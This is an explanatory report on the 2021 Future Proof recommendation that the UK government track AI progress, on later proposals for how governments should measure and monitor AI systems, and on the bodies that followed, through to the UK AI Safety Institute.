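# The Future Proof report's call for the UK government to monitor AI progress

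## What did Future Proof ask the government to do about AI?

*Future Proof* (2021), by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, is a report on how the United Kingdom should prepare for global disasters. One of its nineteen recommendations is that the government should have its own staff and methods for tracking how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing and anticipating its effects on society. *Future Proof* puts the cost at about £600,000 a year.

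The publisher was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank founded in 2020, according to TIME. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had written *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, and had advised the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's office. Mercer and Dannreuther, who co-founded CLTR, were both former officials. Mercer had been a policy adviser at the Department for International Development, and Dannreuther a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. CLTR had not yet made its first hire. The EA Infrastructure Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021) listed $100,000 for CLTR.

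Ord and colleagues released the report on 2 June 2021, when ministers had several relevant decisions ahead of them. Covid-19 had cost the country more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. The Integrated Review, the government's new statement of security, defence and foreign policy, had promised a national resilience strategy and an AI strategy, and the AI strategy came out that September. A Comprehensive Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, was also due, so the report took the form of a list of things to do within twelve months, ten of them costed.

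### Extreme risks, and AI among them

Future Proof used "extreme risks" to mean high-impact threats with a global reach. These include global catastrophic risks, which could cause great loss of life or value worldwide (many researchers use the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough yardstick), and existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. An existential catastrophe has no precedent, so nobody can estimate its likelihood from past cases, as insurers do with floods. Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Climate change and nuclear war are the best-known extreme risks, but Future Proof concentrated on biological threats and AI because policymakers paid those much less attention.

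Three specialists contributed to the AI chapter: Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER); Jade Leung, a policy adviser at the AI company OpenAI who also sat on CLTR's board; and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. They sorted the risks by how the harm comes about. Misuse risks arise when people use AI unethically, such as by faking videos to disrupt politics. Accident risks arise when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and they become more serious as AI is used in vehicles and energy systems. Structural risks take longer to appear. Wide use of AI may change economic and political incentives and eventually lock in discrimination, put many people out of work or concentrate power in a few companies and states.

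The chapter also discusses the prospect of AI as capable as a human being across the board, giving 2040 as the median date in a survey of hundreds of scientists. Six days after publication, Chivers (2021), a science writer reviewing the report for the website UnHerd, cited surveys from 2014 and 2016 in which the median researcher saw an even chance by 2050, and noted that only about a third of those asked had replied. These two sympathetic accounts gave dates ten years apart, so policymakers had very little evidence to work with.

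Each policy area in the report carries a traffic-light rating. Green means that the government already gives the area extensive attention compared with others, and red means that it almost entirely neglects it. AI got amber, meaning some but limited policy focus. The UK already had several AI bodies in June 2021. The Office for AI, which a statement by DCMS, the culture and digital department, describes as a joint unit with the business department, was responsible for AI policy. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) gave advice and already did some monitoring. The AI Council, a group of outside experts, had drawn up a roadmap with sixteen recommendations for a national strategy, as techUK reported in *AI Council publish AI Roadmap report*. The UK also had a Regulatory Horizons Council, a digital unit for the health service called NHSX, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national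 institute for data science and AI. Ord and colleagues praised all this activity, but complained that policymakers often discussed bias, transparency and accountability while very little money went into foreseeing the full range of risks that AI safety researchers worry about.

### The recommendation on tracking AI progress

The first of the five AI recommendations is foresight and progress tracking. Future Proof argued that the UK "risks falling behind and taking an overly reactive approach" if it cannot monitor AI progress for itself. Capabilities and uses were both growing fast, and a department that learns of a development only after it has caused trouble will regulate it late. According to the report, monitoring would inform future policy and regulation, and reduce the risks from AI applications that were already spreading into critical areas.

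Most of the proposal concerns capacity inside government for "establishing metrics and mechanisms to assess progress in AI", along with AI's applications and its effects on society. A team that took this brief literally would need labour statistics and accident records as well as test results. A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems, may show that a system has become better at writing software, but it is almost no help in finding out who lost a job as a result. Future Proof also asked for money for outside research projects on foresight and progress tracking. The same team would apparently choose the projects, which would make it a small funder as well as an analyst.

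Future Proof was flexible about where to put the team. The government could create a new body inside CDEI or the Turing Institute, or enlarge existing work, such as CDEI's monitoring. The choice probably matters more than the report suggests. CDEI was a government advisory body, whereas the Turing Institute does research at arm's length from ministers, so a team there would not fit well with the call for capacity inside government.

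In either place, the team would work alongside existing trackers. CDEI's AI Barometer surveyed the opportunities and risks of AI in the UK sector by sector. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran an AI Observatory with data on national policies, and Stanford University published the AI Index, a regular collection of figures on research, performance and investment. Future Proof does not say what a government team would add to these. Presumably it would answer the particular questions of British ministers and regulators, which no international index is designed to do.

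The £600,000 is small beside most of the other costed proposals that bear on AI or on risk in general:

| Proposal in *Future Proof* | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Stress-testing of computer and AI systems | £200,000 |
| **Foresight and progress tracking in AI** | **£600,000** |
| A standing team to run disaster scenarios and challenge plans | £800,000 |
| Technical AI expertise in government | £1.5 million |
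| A safety authority for defence software | £5 million |
| Reform of risk management, with a Chief Risk Officer | £8.3 million |
| Free computing for AI safety and socially beneficial research | £35 million |

Including the biosecurity items, the yearly costs in Future Proof add up to £53.4 million (Chivers, who put the total at under £50 million, was a little low), and AI monitoring accounts for roughly 1% of that. Ord and colleagues did not break down the monitoring figure. It would pay for a handful of analysts and a few modest grants. It would hardly pay for the government to run its own tests on large AI systems, since the machines behind recent breakthroughs had become too expensive even for universities, which is why Future Proof also asked for £35 million a year for computing. On the monitoring budget, the government would mostly collect and interpret other people's results.

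Future Proof made four other recommendations on AI. It asked the government to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service through a fellowship modelled on America's TechCongress, and to stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their working lives. It also asked the government to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, and to press other states to do the same. Finally, it called for a replacement for the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which was so strict that no system then under development could meet it.

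### Looking ahead for extreme risks

Monitoring shows how advanced a technology is and how fast it is progressing. To prepare for an extreme risk, someone also has to judge what could go wrong and decide who should deal with it. Future Proof makes proposals for that in other chapters.

The risk-management chapter, to which Sam Hilton of CSER contributed, credits the UK for its horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter to policy later. However, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's main internal ranking of risks, tended to leave out future risks and low-probability ones. Ord and Mercer returned to the point in 2022 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, in CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, which put the NSRA's time horizon at two years. A danger that experts expect around 2040 has little chance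 of entering such a ranking, however well a monitoring team documents progress towards it.

Outsiders could not easily point out the gap. At a hearing in the UK Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones complained that the public cannot see the NSRA and that parliamentarians can see it only with great difficulty. Its public counterpart, the National Risk Register, was also flawed. Before Covid-19, it estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people.

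Ord and colleagues proposed the "three lines of defence", a model borrowed from private companies. Units of two to six civil servants in the departments would manage particular risks day to day. A Chief Risk Officer, heading a new Office of Risk Management, would assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute, accountable to Parliament, would audit the departments, identify risks that clearly belonged to no minister, and publish a report alongside each NSRA and Spending Review.

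AI monitoring would fit well into this system, though Future Proof does not make the link. The Chief Risk Officer was to regularly assess how well existing safeguards would hold. Safeguards such as those against automated hacking become less effective as AI improves, and a monitoring team could tell the officer when to reassess them. AI would also have been a fair example for the Institute of a risk without a clear owner, since the Office for AI answered to two departments.

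The call to monitor AI progress is most closely connected to the report's proposals on forecasting. The research chapter, whose contributor was Haydn Belfield of CSER, recommends improving long-term forecasts through tournaments in which people make numerical predictions that events can prove wrong, an approach championed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Cosmic Bazaar, the civil service's internal forecasting platform, might lead the work. Such predictions need a quantity that somebody measures consistently. A prediction that some system will pass 90% on a given benchmark by a given date can be scored, provided the benchmark is still in use then, whereas a prediction that AI will be much better in five years can't. The metrics from the AI chapter would have given forecasters questions to answer and, later, results to check their predictions against.

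### What the authors left open

The monitoring recommendation takes up barely a page and omits much of what would determine its value. It gives no example of a metric, leaving the new team to find some. It says the findings should inform "future AI policy and regulation" but doesn't name who should receive them, which could be a minister, a regulator, a parliamentary committee or the general public. Future Proof is more specific about the team that would run disaster scenarios. It suggests that this team's results go to a designated body, possibly Parliament or the new Office of Risk Management, responsible for ensuring that officials use them.

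Future Proof also set no threshold for action. If the team had reported a year later that AI systems were improving twice as fast as expected, nobody in the scheme would have had to act.

The most serious gap may be that Ord and colleagues did not propose that AI developers disclose anything to the government. Axios pointed out in *The world needs a chief risk officer* that private firms carry out much of AI research, and a monitoring team can read what those firms publish but not what they hold back. Ord and colleagues did support duties on companies in the biosecurity chapter, where they wanted firms that synthesise DNA to screen every order for dangerous pathogens. The nearest equivalent for AI is a line in the research chapter, where they hoped that publicly funded computing would help outsiders to audit commercial systems.

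Some of this vagueness is normal in a document written to win government funding, because the details can be settled after the money is approved. Two months later, Whittlestone discussed several of the missing details in a paper with Jack Clark, whom Ord and colleagues thank for his help with Future Proof.

### Reception in 2021

Commentators liked the report but said little about AI monitoring. Chivers mentioned it in half a sentence, as one of several "relatively commonsense suggestions", and praised the proposal on nuclear command more warmly. Axios thought the report should be required reading for world leaders, but it singled out the chief risk officers and did not mention monitoring. The people who wrote the report also emphasised other proposals. In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, Ord and Dannreuther pressed for DNA screening,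 better risk management and international leadership. On AI, they asked only that extreme risks have a firm place in the coming strategy. In CSER's *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, published on launch day, Belfield and a co-author argued for safety research and forecasting.

Within government, the minister Penny Mordaunt most clearly echoed the report's call. Mordaunt (2021), in *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021*, said that officials needed to follow the work of Ord's institute in Oxford on humanity's prospects "against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters". She did not name *Future Proof*. She also blamed past surprises, including Covid-19, on a failure to connect the available information rather than a lack of data, which is a fair warning against relying on new metrics alone. CSER (2022) reported that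 *Future Proof* had been well received "at the highest levels" and that Ó hÉigeartaigh had met Mordaunt, but CSER helped write *Future Proof* and is not a neutral source.

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which called for a Government Chief Risk Officer and criticised the NSRA's short time frame. Both points match *Future Proof*, though two of the committee's members, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, had endorsed that report in its opening pages. The call for AI monitoring had no similar backing, and in their 2022 follow-up for CSER, written after the national AI strategy came out, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer were still asking the government to improve its "foresight and progress tracking in AI development".

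## How would a government monitor AI progress?

Ord and colleagues proposed spending £600,000 a year on staff inside government and on outside research projects, but described neither in much detail. On 31 August, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) provided that detail in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, explaining what such a team could measure, what data it could use, and who should do the work.

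Whittlestone and Clark had both helped with *Future Proof*, Whittlestone as a contributor to its AI chapter, and they thank Angus Mercer for discussion and feedback on their working paper. The paper, however, addresses governments in general, contains no budget and does not list *Future Proof* among its references. Clark worked at the AI company Anthropic and had co-written the 2021 edition of Stanford's AI Index, so he had experience collecting the kind of figures the paper recommends.

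### Measurement and monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark point out that AI keeps catching governments off guard. Private firms such as Clearview AI spread face recognition around the world before governments had worked out how to respond, and much the same happened with deepfakes, videos altered convincingly with AI. Officials mostly learn about AI by convening experts, which is slow and irregular. Whittlestone and Clark accept that this may be the best method when very little is known, but without any continuous monitoring, a government won't know when to convene experts. Inflation and road traffic are tracked with regular statistics, and Whittlestone and Clark think AI should be too.

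Measurement, in their usage, means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. An official first decides what the government needs to know, then looks for a suitable tool or pays someone to build one. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to see what changes. For example, a government could test whether speech-recognition software copes with regional accents, then monitor it by running the same test after every update. Comparing several such series can show more than any one of them alone. If the comparison showed that AI for attacking computer systems was improving much faster than AI for defending them, a government might put money into defence.

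### What to watch, and with what data

Monitoring would cover both AI systems already in use and new capabilities emerging from research. For systems in use, a government would look for harmful bias, possible misuse, and poor robustness, where performance collapses in unfamiliar conditions. If no accepted test existed for one of these problems, the government would fund the development of one. For new capabilities, it would track which research fields are growing and how mature the technology is in areas that ministers care about. One British suggestion is that NHSX, the health service's digital unit, survey the state of AI in medical diagnosis, find out where NHS data would help, and then hold competitions.

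All this assumes that AI progress is at least partly foreseeable. Whittlestone and Clark point out that the AI systems affecting society in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade. They also cite scaling laws, patterns in how AI systems improve with more computing power and data, which give a rough idea of systems that nobody has built yet.

Much of the data already existed, because AI researchers publish so much of their work:

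| Data | What it could show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Progress on particular tasks | ImageNet for recognising images, SuperGLUE for language |
| Publication counts | Where researchers are putting their effort | Computer vision made up 31.7% of AI preprints in 2020 |
| Computing power | Who can build the most capable systems | Estimates of the computation behind a published result |
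| Datasets | How a field is advancing, and whom its data leaves out | Image collections growing from millions of pictures to billions |
| Funding and spending | Where AI is likely to spread next | Spending on AI in each sector of the economy |
| Recorded harms | What goes wrong in use | A national version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures |

Some benchmarks are more informative in combination. Researchers have made harder variants of ImageNet, one with unaltered photographs that confuse AI systems and another with cartoons and sculptures of familiar things. If scores on the original rise much faster than scores on the variants, the technology is becoming more capable without becoming equally dependable. Other fields, such as robotics, have no good benchmark, because robots are expensive to test and hard to compare between laboratories. Amazon ran an annual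 contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items from shelves, then dropped it, apparently because progress disappointed the company. Whittlestone and Clark thought governments might sponsor better tests.

Computing power may give the earliest sign of AI progress. Language models trained with more of it have greater potential to do good or harm. A government that knows where the largest concentrations of computing power are therefore has some idea of who will deploy the next powerful system.

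### What the information is for

The most immediate use of monitoring is to check whether products comply with regulation. Suppliers keep updating AI systems with new data, so a system that passed a fairness test last year may fail it now. A government could also publish rankings, similar to the Energy Star label for energy-efficient appliances, so that companies compete to rank well. Better measures would support common standards for assessing an AI system's impact before release. Whittlestone and Clark feared that without government involvement, industry would write those standards and "mark their own work".

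A government could also use publication counts and benchmark scores in industrial policy, to compare its country's research with its rivals' and see where grants might do most good. A field that is progressing quickly with few researchers may deserve more money. If a field has many papers but flat scores, it probably needs help with a specific obstacle.

Early warning is the use of monitoring closest to the concerns of *Future Proof*. If AI systems that act on their own began to work well outside the laboratory, officials could start drafting rules for overseeing them before companies sold them widely. But the paper devotes little space to extreme risks. A finance ministry that cared only about growth could justify paying for most of the programme, and that may be deliberate.

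### Who does the work

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the goals and keep the core infrastructure in-house, including combined datasets, indexes and search tools. Universities and companies could do some of the rest under contract, particularly where it needs deep technical expertise. In-house staff would work closely with policymakers, so their work would answer the questions policymakers have. They would also advise other departments, and the government could use their tools for new questions without depending on a supplier.

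The paper recommends starting with small pilots, each designed to meet a specific policy need, with named officials waiting for the results. One would examine whom existing AI datasets represent and pay for new data to fill the gaps. Others would hold contests to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, or track how AI is deployed for economically important tasks, to see how jobs may change. The scheme could range from extra money for a team that already does similar work to a new department.

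### Face recognition as a worked example

Whittlestone and Clark illustrate their idea with tests of software that analyses faces. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. IBM updated its system in response. However, this was a single audit that no one was required to repeat.

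The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a much larger test. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records. Unlike the programs in *Gender Shades*, these algorithms decide whether two photographs show the same person. (Grother and colleagues complained that people often confuse the two tasks. Whittlestone and Clark also confuse them.) A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

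Results like these can help a government decide which algorithm to buy. On visa and immigration photographs, most algorithms produced the most false positives for African and East Asian faces, but several from China did well on East Asian faces. When searching a whole database, some highly accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups. A police force that had read the results could have chosen one of those algorithms.

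Whittlestone and Clark wanted to replace occasional audits with regular tests, in which a government would run commercial products on ready-made sets of photographs. Regulators would see which products fell below a given standard, and companies would have a reason to fix the problem before the next test.

NIST has since come close to this. Developers can submit a new algorithm every four months, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page lists error rates by age, sex and race in a table updated in March 2025. A year later, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported another round of results with new entrants.

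The main difference is that developers choose whether to take part in NIST's tests. In 2019 they submitted some algorithms as prototypes, and NIST does not test finished commercial products. Amazon, which was selling face-scanning software to American police, did not take part in that year's test because its cloud-based system did not fit NIST's procedures, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*.

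### No privileged access, and a warning

Whittlestone and Clark wanted the government to monitor AI products it could buy on the open market, without needing their makers' cooperation. In a footnote, they ruled out "privileged access to internal IP", so officials would see only what an ordinary customer sees. They allowed one exception for national security, where companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats. The restriction made the scheme easier to start, since it required no new law and gave companies, including Clark's employer, little to object to. But it also meant that a government could examine a system only once it was on sale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, later tested models before their release.

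Whittlestone and Clark were more worried that a government might set up a "measurement body" that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and produces figures that aren't used in any particular decision. Their advice about pilots and named officials is meant to prevent this.

British policing later provided an example of the danger. The Home Office (2025) and police bodies commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the facial recognition algorithm that forces use to search the Police National Database. Whittlestone and Clark had mentioned the laboratory as a body with close enough links to government to do such work. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that it found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The tests measured the bias well, but the data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only a week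 before issuing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office.

A government can have a good test and still let a bad decision stand for a long time. Documents behind Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that officials had known about the bias for over a year. Police forces had successfully argued against a correction because it gave them fewer potential suspects. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a Home Office minister told Parliament that the government had already acted on the findings.

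### Three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen "over the coming years" if governments did not build this capacity:

- Companies would take advantage of the missing oversight to deploy AI whose costs fall on other people, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
- The gap in knowledge between governments and industry would widen. Policymakers would get unpleasant surprises and write hurried, ill-informed laws.
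- Someone else would fill the gap, most likely industry, by paying for measurement schemes that serve narrow commercial interests.

They promised only "some version of" these outcomes, with no dates or quantities, so nobody could score these promises by the standard of the forecasting tournaments in *Future Proof*.

### Would the numbers tell governments enough?

A government that tracks AI progress with the available metrics may measure the wrong things. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of how the UK government and its regulators could monitor AI, describes several ways benchmarks mislead. Test questions can end up in a system's training data, by accident or on purpose, in which case a high score does not carry over to new problems. Benchmarks also cover accuracy far better than effects on society. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments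 could restrain advanced AI, still lists poor benchmarks among the obstacles.

The gap can be wide in face recognition, where no benchmark measures the mistakes police make when they act on the software's results. In some investigations, police set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for every search. The algorithm's false positive rate then hardly matters, because a person has to judge whether any of the candidates match, and Grother and colleagues did not test that judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken match. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

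Whittlestone and Clark wanted a national record of harms as well as benchmarks, and accepted that datasets cannot capture everything that AI does to a society. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) developed this idea by proposing to connect data on how people use AI with data on incidents and impacts. For choosing early-warning signs, *Artificial Canaries* recommends asking experts to draw causal graphs, diagrams of which advances would make others possible. Such a diagram would at least help a government explain why it is watching a given metric, though it will have to keep revising its list of metrics.

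Bronwyn Howell (2024) is more sceptical in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. She argues that regulators in any industry know less than the companies they oversee, and that AI developers themselves are still finding out what their systems can do. She borrows the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which they can't. Risk management will not anticipate genuine surprises, because they are a form of uncertainty. Howell was criticising the European Union's AI Act and American rules for federal agencies, but her argument applies to any government team that monitors AI progress.

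Whittlestone and Clark have a decent answer, since measurement in their sense only has to reduce uncertainty. If developers don't fully understand their own systems, that is a reason to test them more, and an outside tester may well notice something the company missed. Howell is still right that nobody designs a test for an ability that nobody has imagined. Howell proposes hiring people who understand both the technology and the industries that use it, and who can make decisions without complete information. An in-house monitoring team would be one way to train them.

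Unreleased systems are harder to monitor. The research group Epoch keeps a database of notable AI models, which relies on what developers publish. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the database therefore misses unreleased models and only covers past developments. Developers have also become more secretive. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. *The Closing Window* describes a possible result of this secrecy, in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

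The best defence of the 2021 design is that most people encounter AI through products, which a government can buy and test without anyone's permission. Testing products is a reasonable way to start monitoring problems like biased face recognition. But a company may use a system internally to speed up its own AI research and never sell it. Under the customer-access rule, a government could not monitor such a system at all, and the only real solution is to require or persuade developers to disclose more.

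### The Ada Lovelace Institute's version

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, differs most clearly from Whittlestone and Clark on disclosure. Its study, supported by DCMS, adopts their definitions of measurement and monitoring and agrees about starting with small pilots. But it argues that a government should use powers that no customer has. Ministers could require developers to report, in a standard form, the computing power and data behind their models. Cloud companies could demand the same report from those who rent machines for training. Disclosure could become a legal duty for systems above some threshold of risk.

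The institute also gives much more of the work to regulators. The agencies that oversee medical devices and care providers already deal with the makers of diagnostic tools, so they can judge better than a central team what a new AI product means for patients. They could learn more through inspections, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. All of this takes time and money. A sandbox typically takes at least six months to set up, and the larger British ombudsman schemes cost from the low tens of millions of pounds to about £250 million a year, compared with the £600,000 in *Future Proof*.

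By 2023, foundation models had provided another reason for a central team. These are general systems that can each serve as the basis for hundreds of applications. Duolingo and Khan Academy, for example, were building products on OpenAI's GPT-4. If every regulator questioned OpenAI separately, the company would face overlapping and possibly conflicting demands. The institute suggested that one body deal with the developers of such models and pass information between them and the regulators.

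Its most practical proposal was that the government ask developers to give notice of large training runs, which would provide some warning before a model existed. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had just promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. Whittlestone had also moved in this direction, and in June 2023 outlined a voluntary pilot with Nikhil Mulani. Under the pilot, the government would follow leading developers' own tests of their models and the computing power they required, which would show it far more than an ordinary customer could see.

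## Which UK bodies took on the task, and did the report bring them about?

The UK government had promised to monitor AI progress nearly two years before Whittlestone and Mulani outlined that pilot. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, called "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI" critical and said the government would work towards one.

The sentence appears in a one-page section on AI risk, near the end of a document mostly about economic growth. The section opens by stating that the government takes seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can but has aims that conflict with ours. It was unusual for a government to put this in writing in 2021. Three years earlier, a House of Lords committee had judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane".

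The governance chapter ends with ten actions, two of which concern extreme risks. The government would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety, and would ask national security officials and leading researchers how to anticipate and prevent catastrophes. Neither action mentions tracking AI progress, so the government could have completed the whole list without doing it.

The government comes closer in a summary at the front of the strategy, where it promises medium- and long-term horizon scanning within six months, by about March 2022, to make itself more aware of AI safety. The Office for AI was responsible for delivering the whole strategy, so it was indirectly responsible for the monitoring pledge. Neither the summary nor the section on risk sets aside money for monitoring or horizon scanning. Horizon scanning is also easier to deliver than monitoring, because a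 team can do it by reading papers and talking to experts, without repeating any measurements.

In the strategy, the government also promised regular "quantitative indicators", but these were meant to measure how well it was carrying out its own plan. A rise in the number of AI companies might have counted as success, for example, but ministers would have learned very little from it about what AI systems could do.

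### Plans without measurements

The Office for AI's white paper on regulation was due in early 2022 but did not appear until March 2023, by which time the UK was on its third prime minister since the strategy. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), a government policy paper in July 2022 asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". That was discouraging for anyone who wanted to watch for capabilities that didn't exist yet. The policy paper left open whether the UK needed a new institution to anticipate future challenges. The Alan Turing Institute warned that regulators lacked AI expertise, coordinated poorly and were short of resources.

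CDEI, which Future Proof had suggested as a possible home for a monitoring team, focused on AI assurance, the checking of AI systems by outside firms so that customers can trust them. Its roadmap described how a private market in such checks might develop. Assurance can help a hospital decide whether to buy a diagnostic tool, but it isn't designed to show ministers how fast the field is moving. CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) absorbed the Office for AI.

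In the March 2023 white paper, the UK Government proposed that existing regulators apply a common set of principles in their own sectors, while a central team did the jobs that no single regulator could. Three of these "central functions" involved some kind of monitoring:

| Central function | What it would monitor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Emerging trends and opportunities in AI development | Adapting the rules in time |
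| Risk | AI risks that cut across sectors, including existential ones | Deciding where the government should intervene |
| Monitoring and evaluation | The effects of the rules themselves | Finding out whether the rules work and whether they hold back innovation |

The risk function had the most in common with what *Future Proof* proposed. It would employ computer scientists, consider unlikely but high-impact threats, and suggest what to do about serious risks that no regulator covered. *Future Proof* had called for an independent institute to do something similar for risks that no minister was responsible for.

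However, metrics appeared mainly under monitoring and evaluation, where they would measure how well the government's rules worked. The white paper acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on how foundation models work "or even the extent of their capabilities", but none of the three functions included testing the models.

The government said it would run the central functions itself at first and might later hand them to an independent body. The plan was still in place in February 2024, when the government's response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, included a section on the new functions. By then, ministers had assigned the examination of the most capable AI systems to a different organisation.

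### Complaints in the summer of 2023

Two reports from the months after the white paper suggest that the 2021 pledge had changed little. In June 2023, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published a joint report on AI policy, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). It said that the government's advisory channels had missed both the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and its use in those models "until ChatGPT was headline news". It described government foresight on AI as "mostly ad hoc", with an effect on policy that often depended on the outlook of the senior people in charge.

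They blamed this partly on where the government looked for advice. Neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT, had been out of favour until about a decade earlier, particularly in Britain, so the senior professors whom officials consulted were often not experts in the methods that had become dominant. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted to dissolve the AI Council and listen more to the leading technology companies. That would have brought in people who knew what was coming, but also made ministers more dependent on firms with a stake in the advice they gave. The report therefore recommended that the state also build up its own research ability.

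Future Proof proposed a dedicated foresight team for the Office for AI, drawn from fields such as economics, law and crisis response. The team would work through scenarios with every department and regularly poll a panel of outside experts. The report argued that foresight needed its own units because urgent work would otherwise push long-term work aside. It also proposed trialling assessments of AI's likely impact for government decisions that involve large sums, very long horizons or commitments that are hard to reverse, modelled on the environmental assessments the UK adopted in 1988. These would have partly addressed Whittlestone and Clark's worry that nobody would use a measurement body's figures.

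Macon-Cooney and colleagues disagree with *Future Proof* about numerical forecasts. They argue that nobody can precisely predict AI progress over the next few years, and that officials should prepare for several possible futures instead of becoming absorbed in "point predictions". But their own case for urgency relies on a measured trend. They write that the computing power used to train leading models was doubling roughly every six months, which would multiply it a million times in a decade. They doubt that the trend will fully hold, but they needed measurements to describe it. Ministers would need similar measurements to know which of the possible futures they were in.

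The second report, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, came in August from the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) and CLTR itself, with Whittlestone and Mulani among its authors. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) listed the lack of long-term "anticipatory governance functions oriented towards technical AI progress" among the barriers to managing AI risk. They wrote that horizon scanning was crucial, but that the government could do more to monitor research and act on the risks it found. They asked for tools and metrics to track job losses, the pace of AI innovation worldwide and public attitudes.

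CLTR had an obvious interest in finding that its advice was still needed, but Janjeva and colleagues probably wouldn't have asked for basic metrics in August 2023 if the government already had a good set.

The advice had also changed since 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark recommended tracking funding as a sign of where AI would spread. Janjeva and colleagues preferred direct knowledge of what models can do over proxies such as a model's size or funding, because future models might learn more from less data and investment. Companies held most of that knowledge, so Janjeva and colleagues suggested that developers report each model's purpose, training data, computing power and test results to a central register.

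### From taskforce to institute

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister. In spring 2023, his government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the group that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. Its original purpose was to secure "sovereign capabilities" and the wide adoption of safe and reliable models, not to monitor AI. Ministers expected it to invest in infrastructure and public procurement.

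Within a few months, the government turned the taskforce towards safety. In May, Sunak met the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss existential risk, and all three signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, he announced an international summit on AI safety. The government put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and then renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

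Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that the only people testing the most advanced models were the companies that built them. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind in the world. Its mandate was to test AI systems so that sudden leaps in the technology would not catch Britain, or the rest of the world, off guard. In 2025, the government, by then Labour, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

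That mandate is very close to the purpose of the team proposed in *Future Proof*, but the taskforce had far more money. Its £100 million was a founding sum, not a yearly budget, but even spread over a decade it would come to £10 million a year, about seventeen times the £600,000 a year that Ord and colleagues had asked for. According to Ritchie and colleagues, it also greatly exceeded what the United States and the European Union gave their equivalents. It was still modest by industry standards. Macon-Cooney and colleagues, who wanted the taskforce to have more, put it at less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget.

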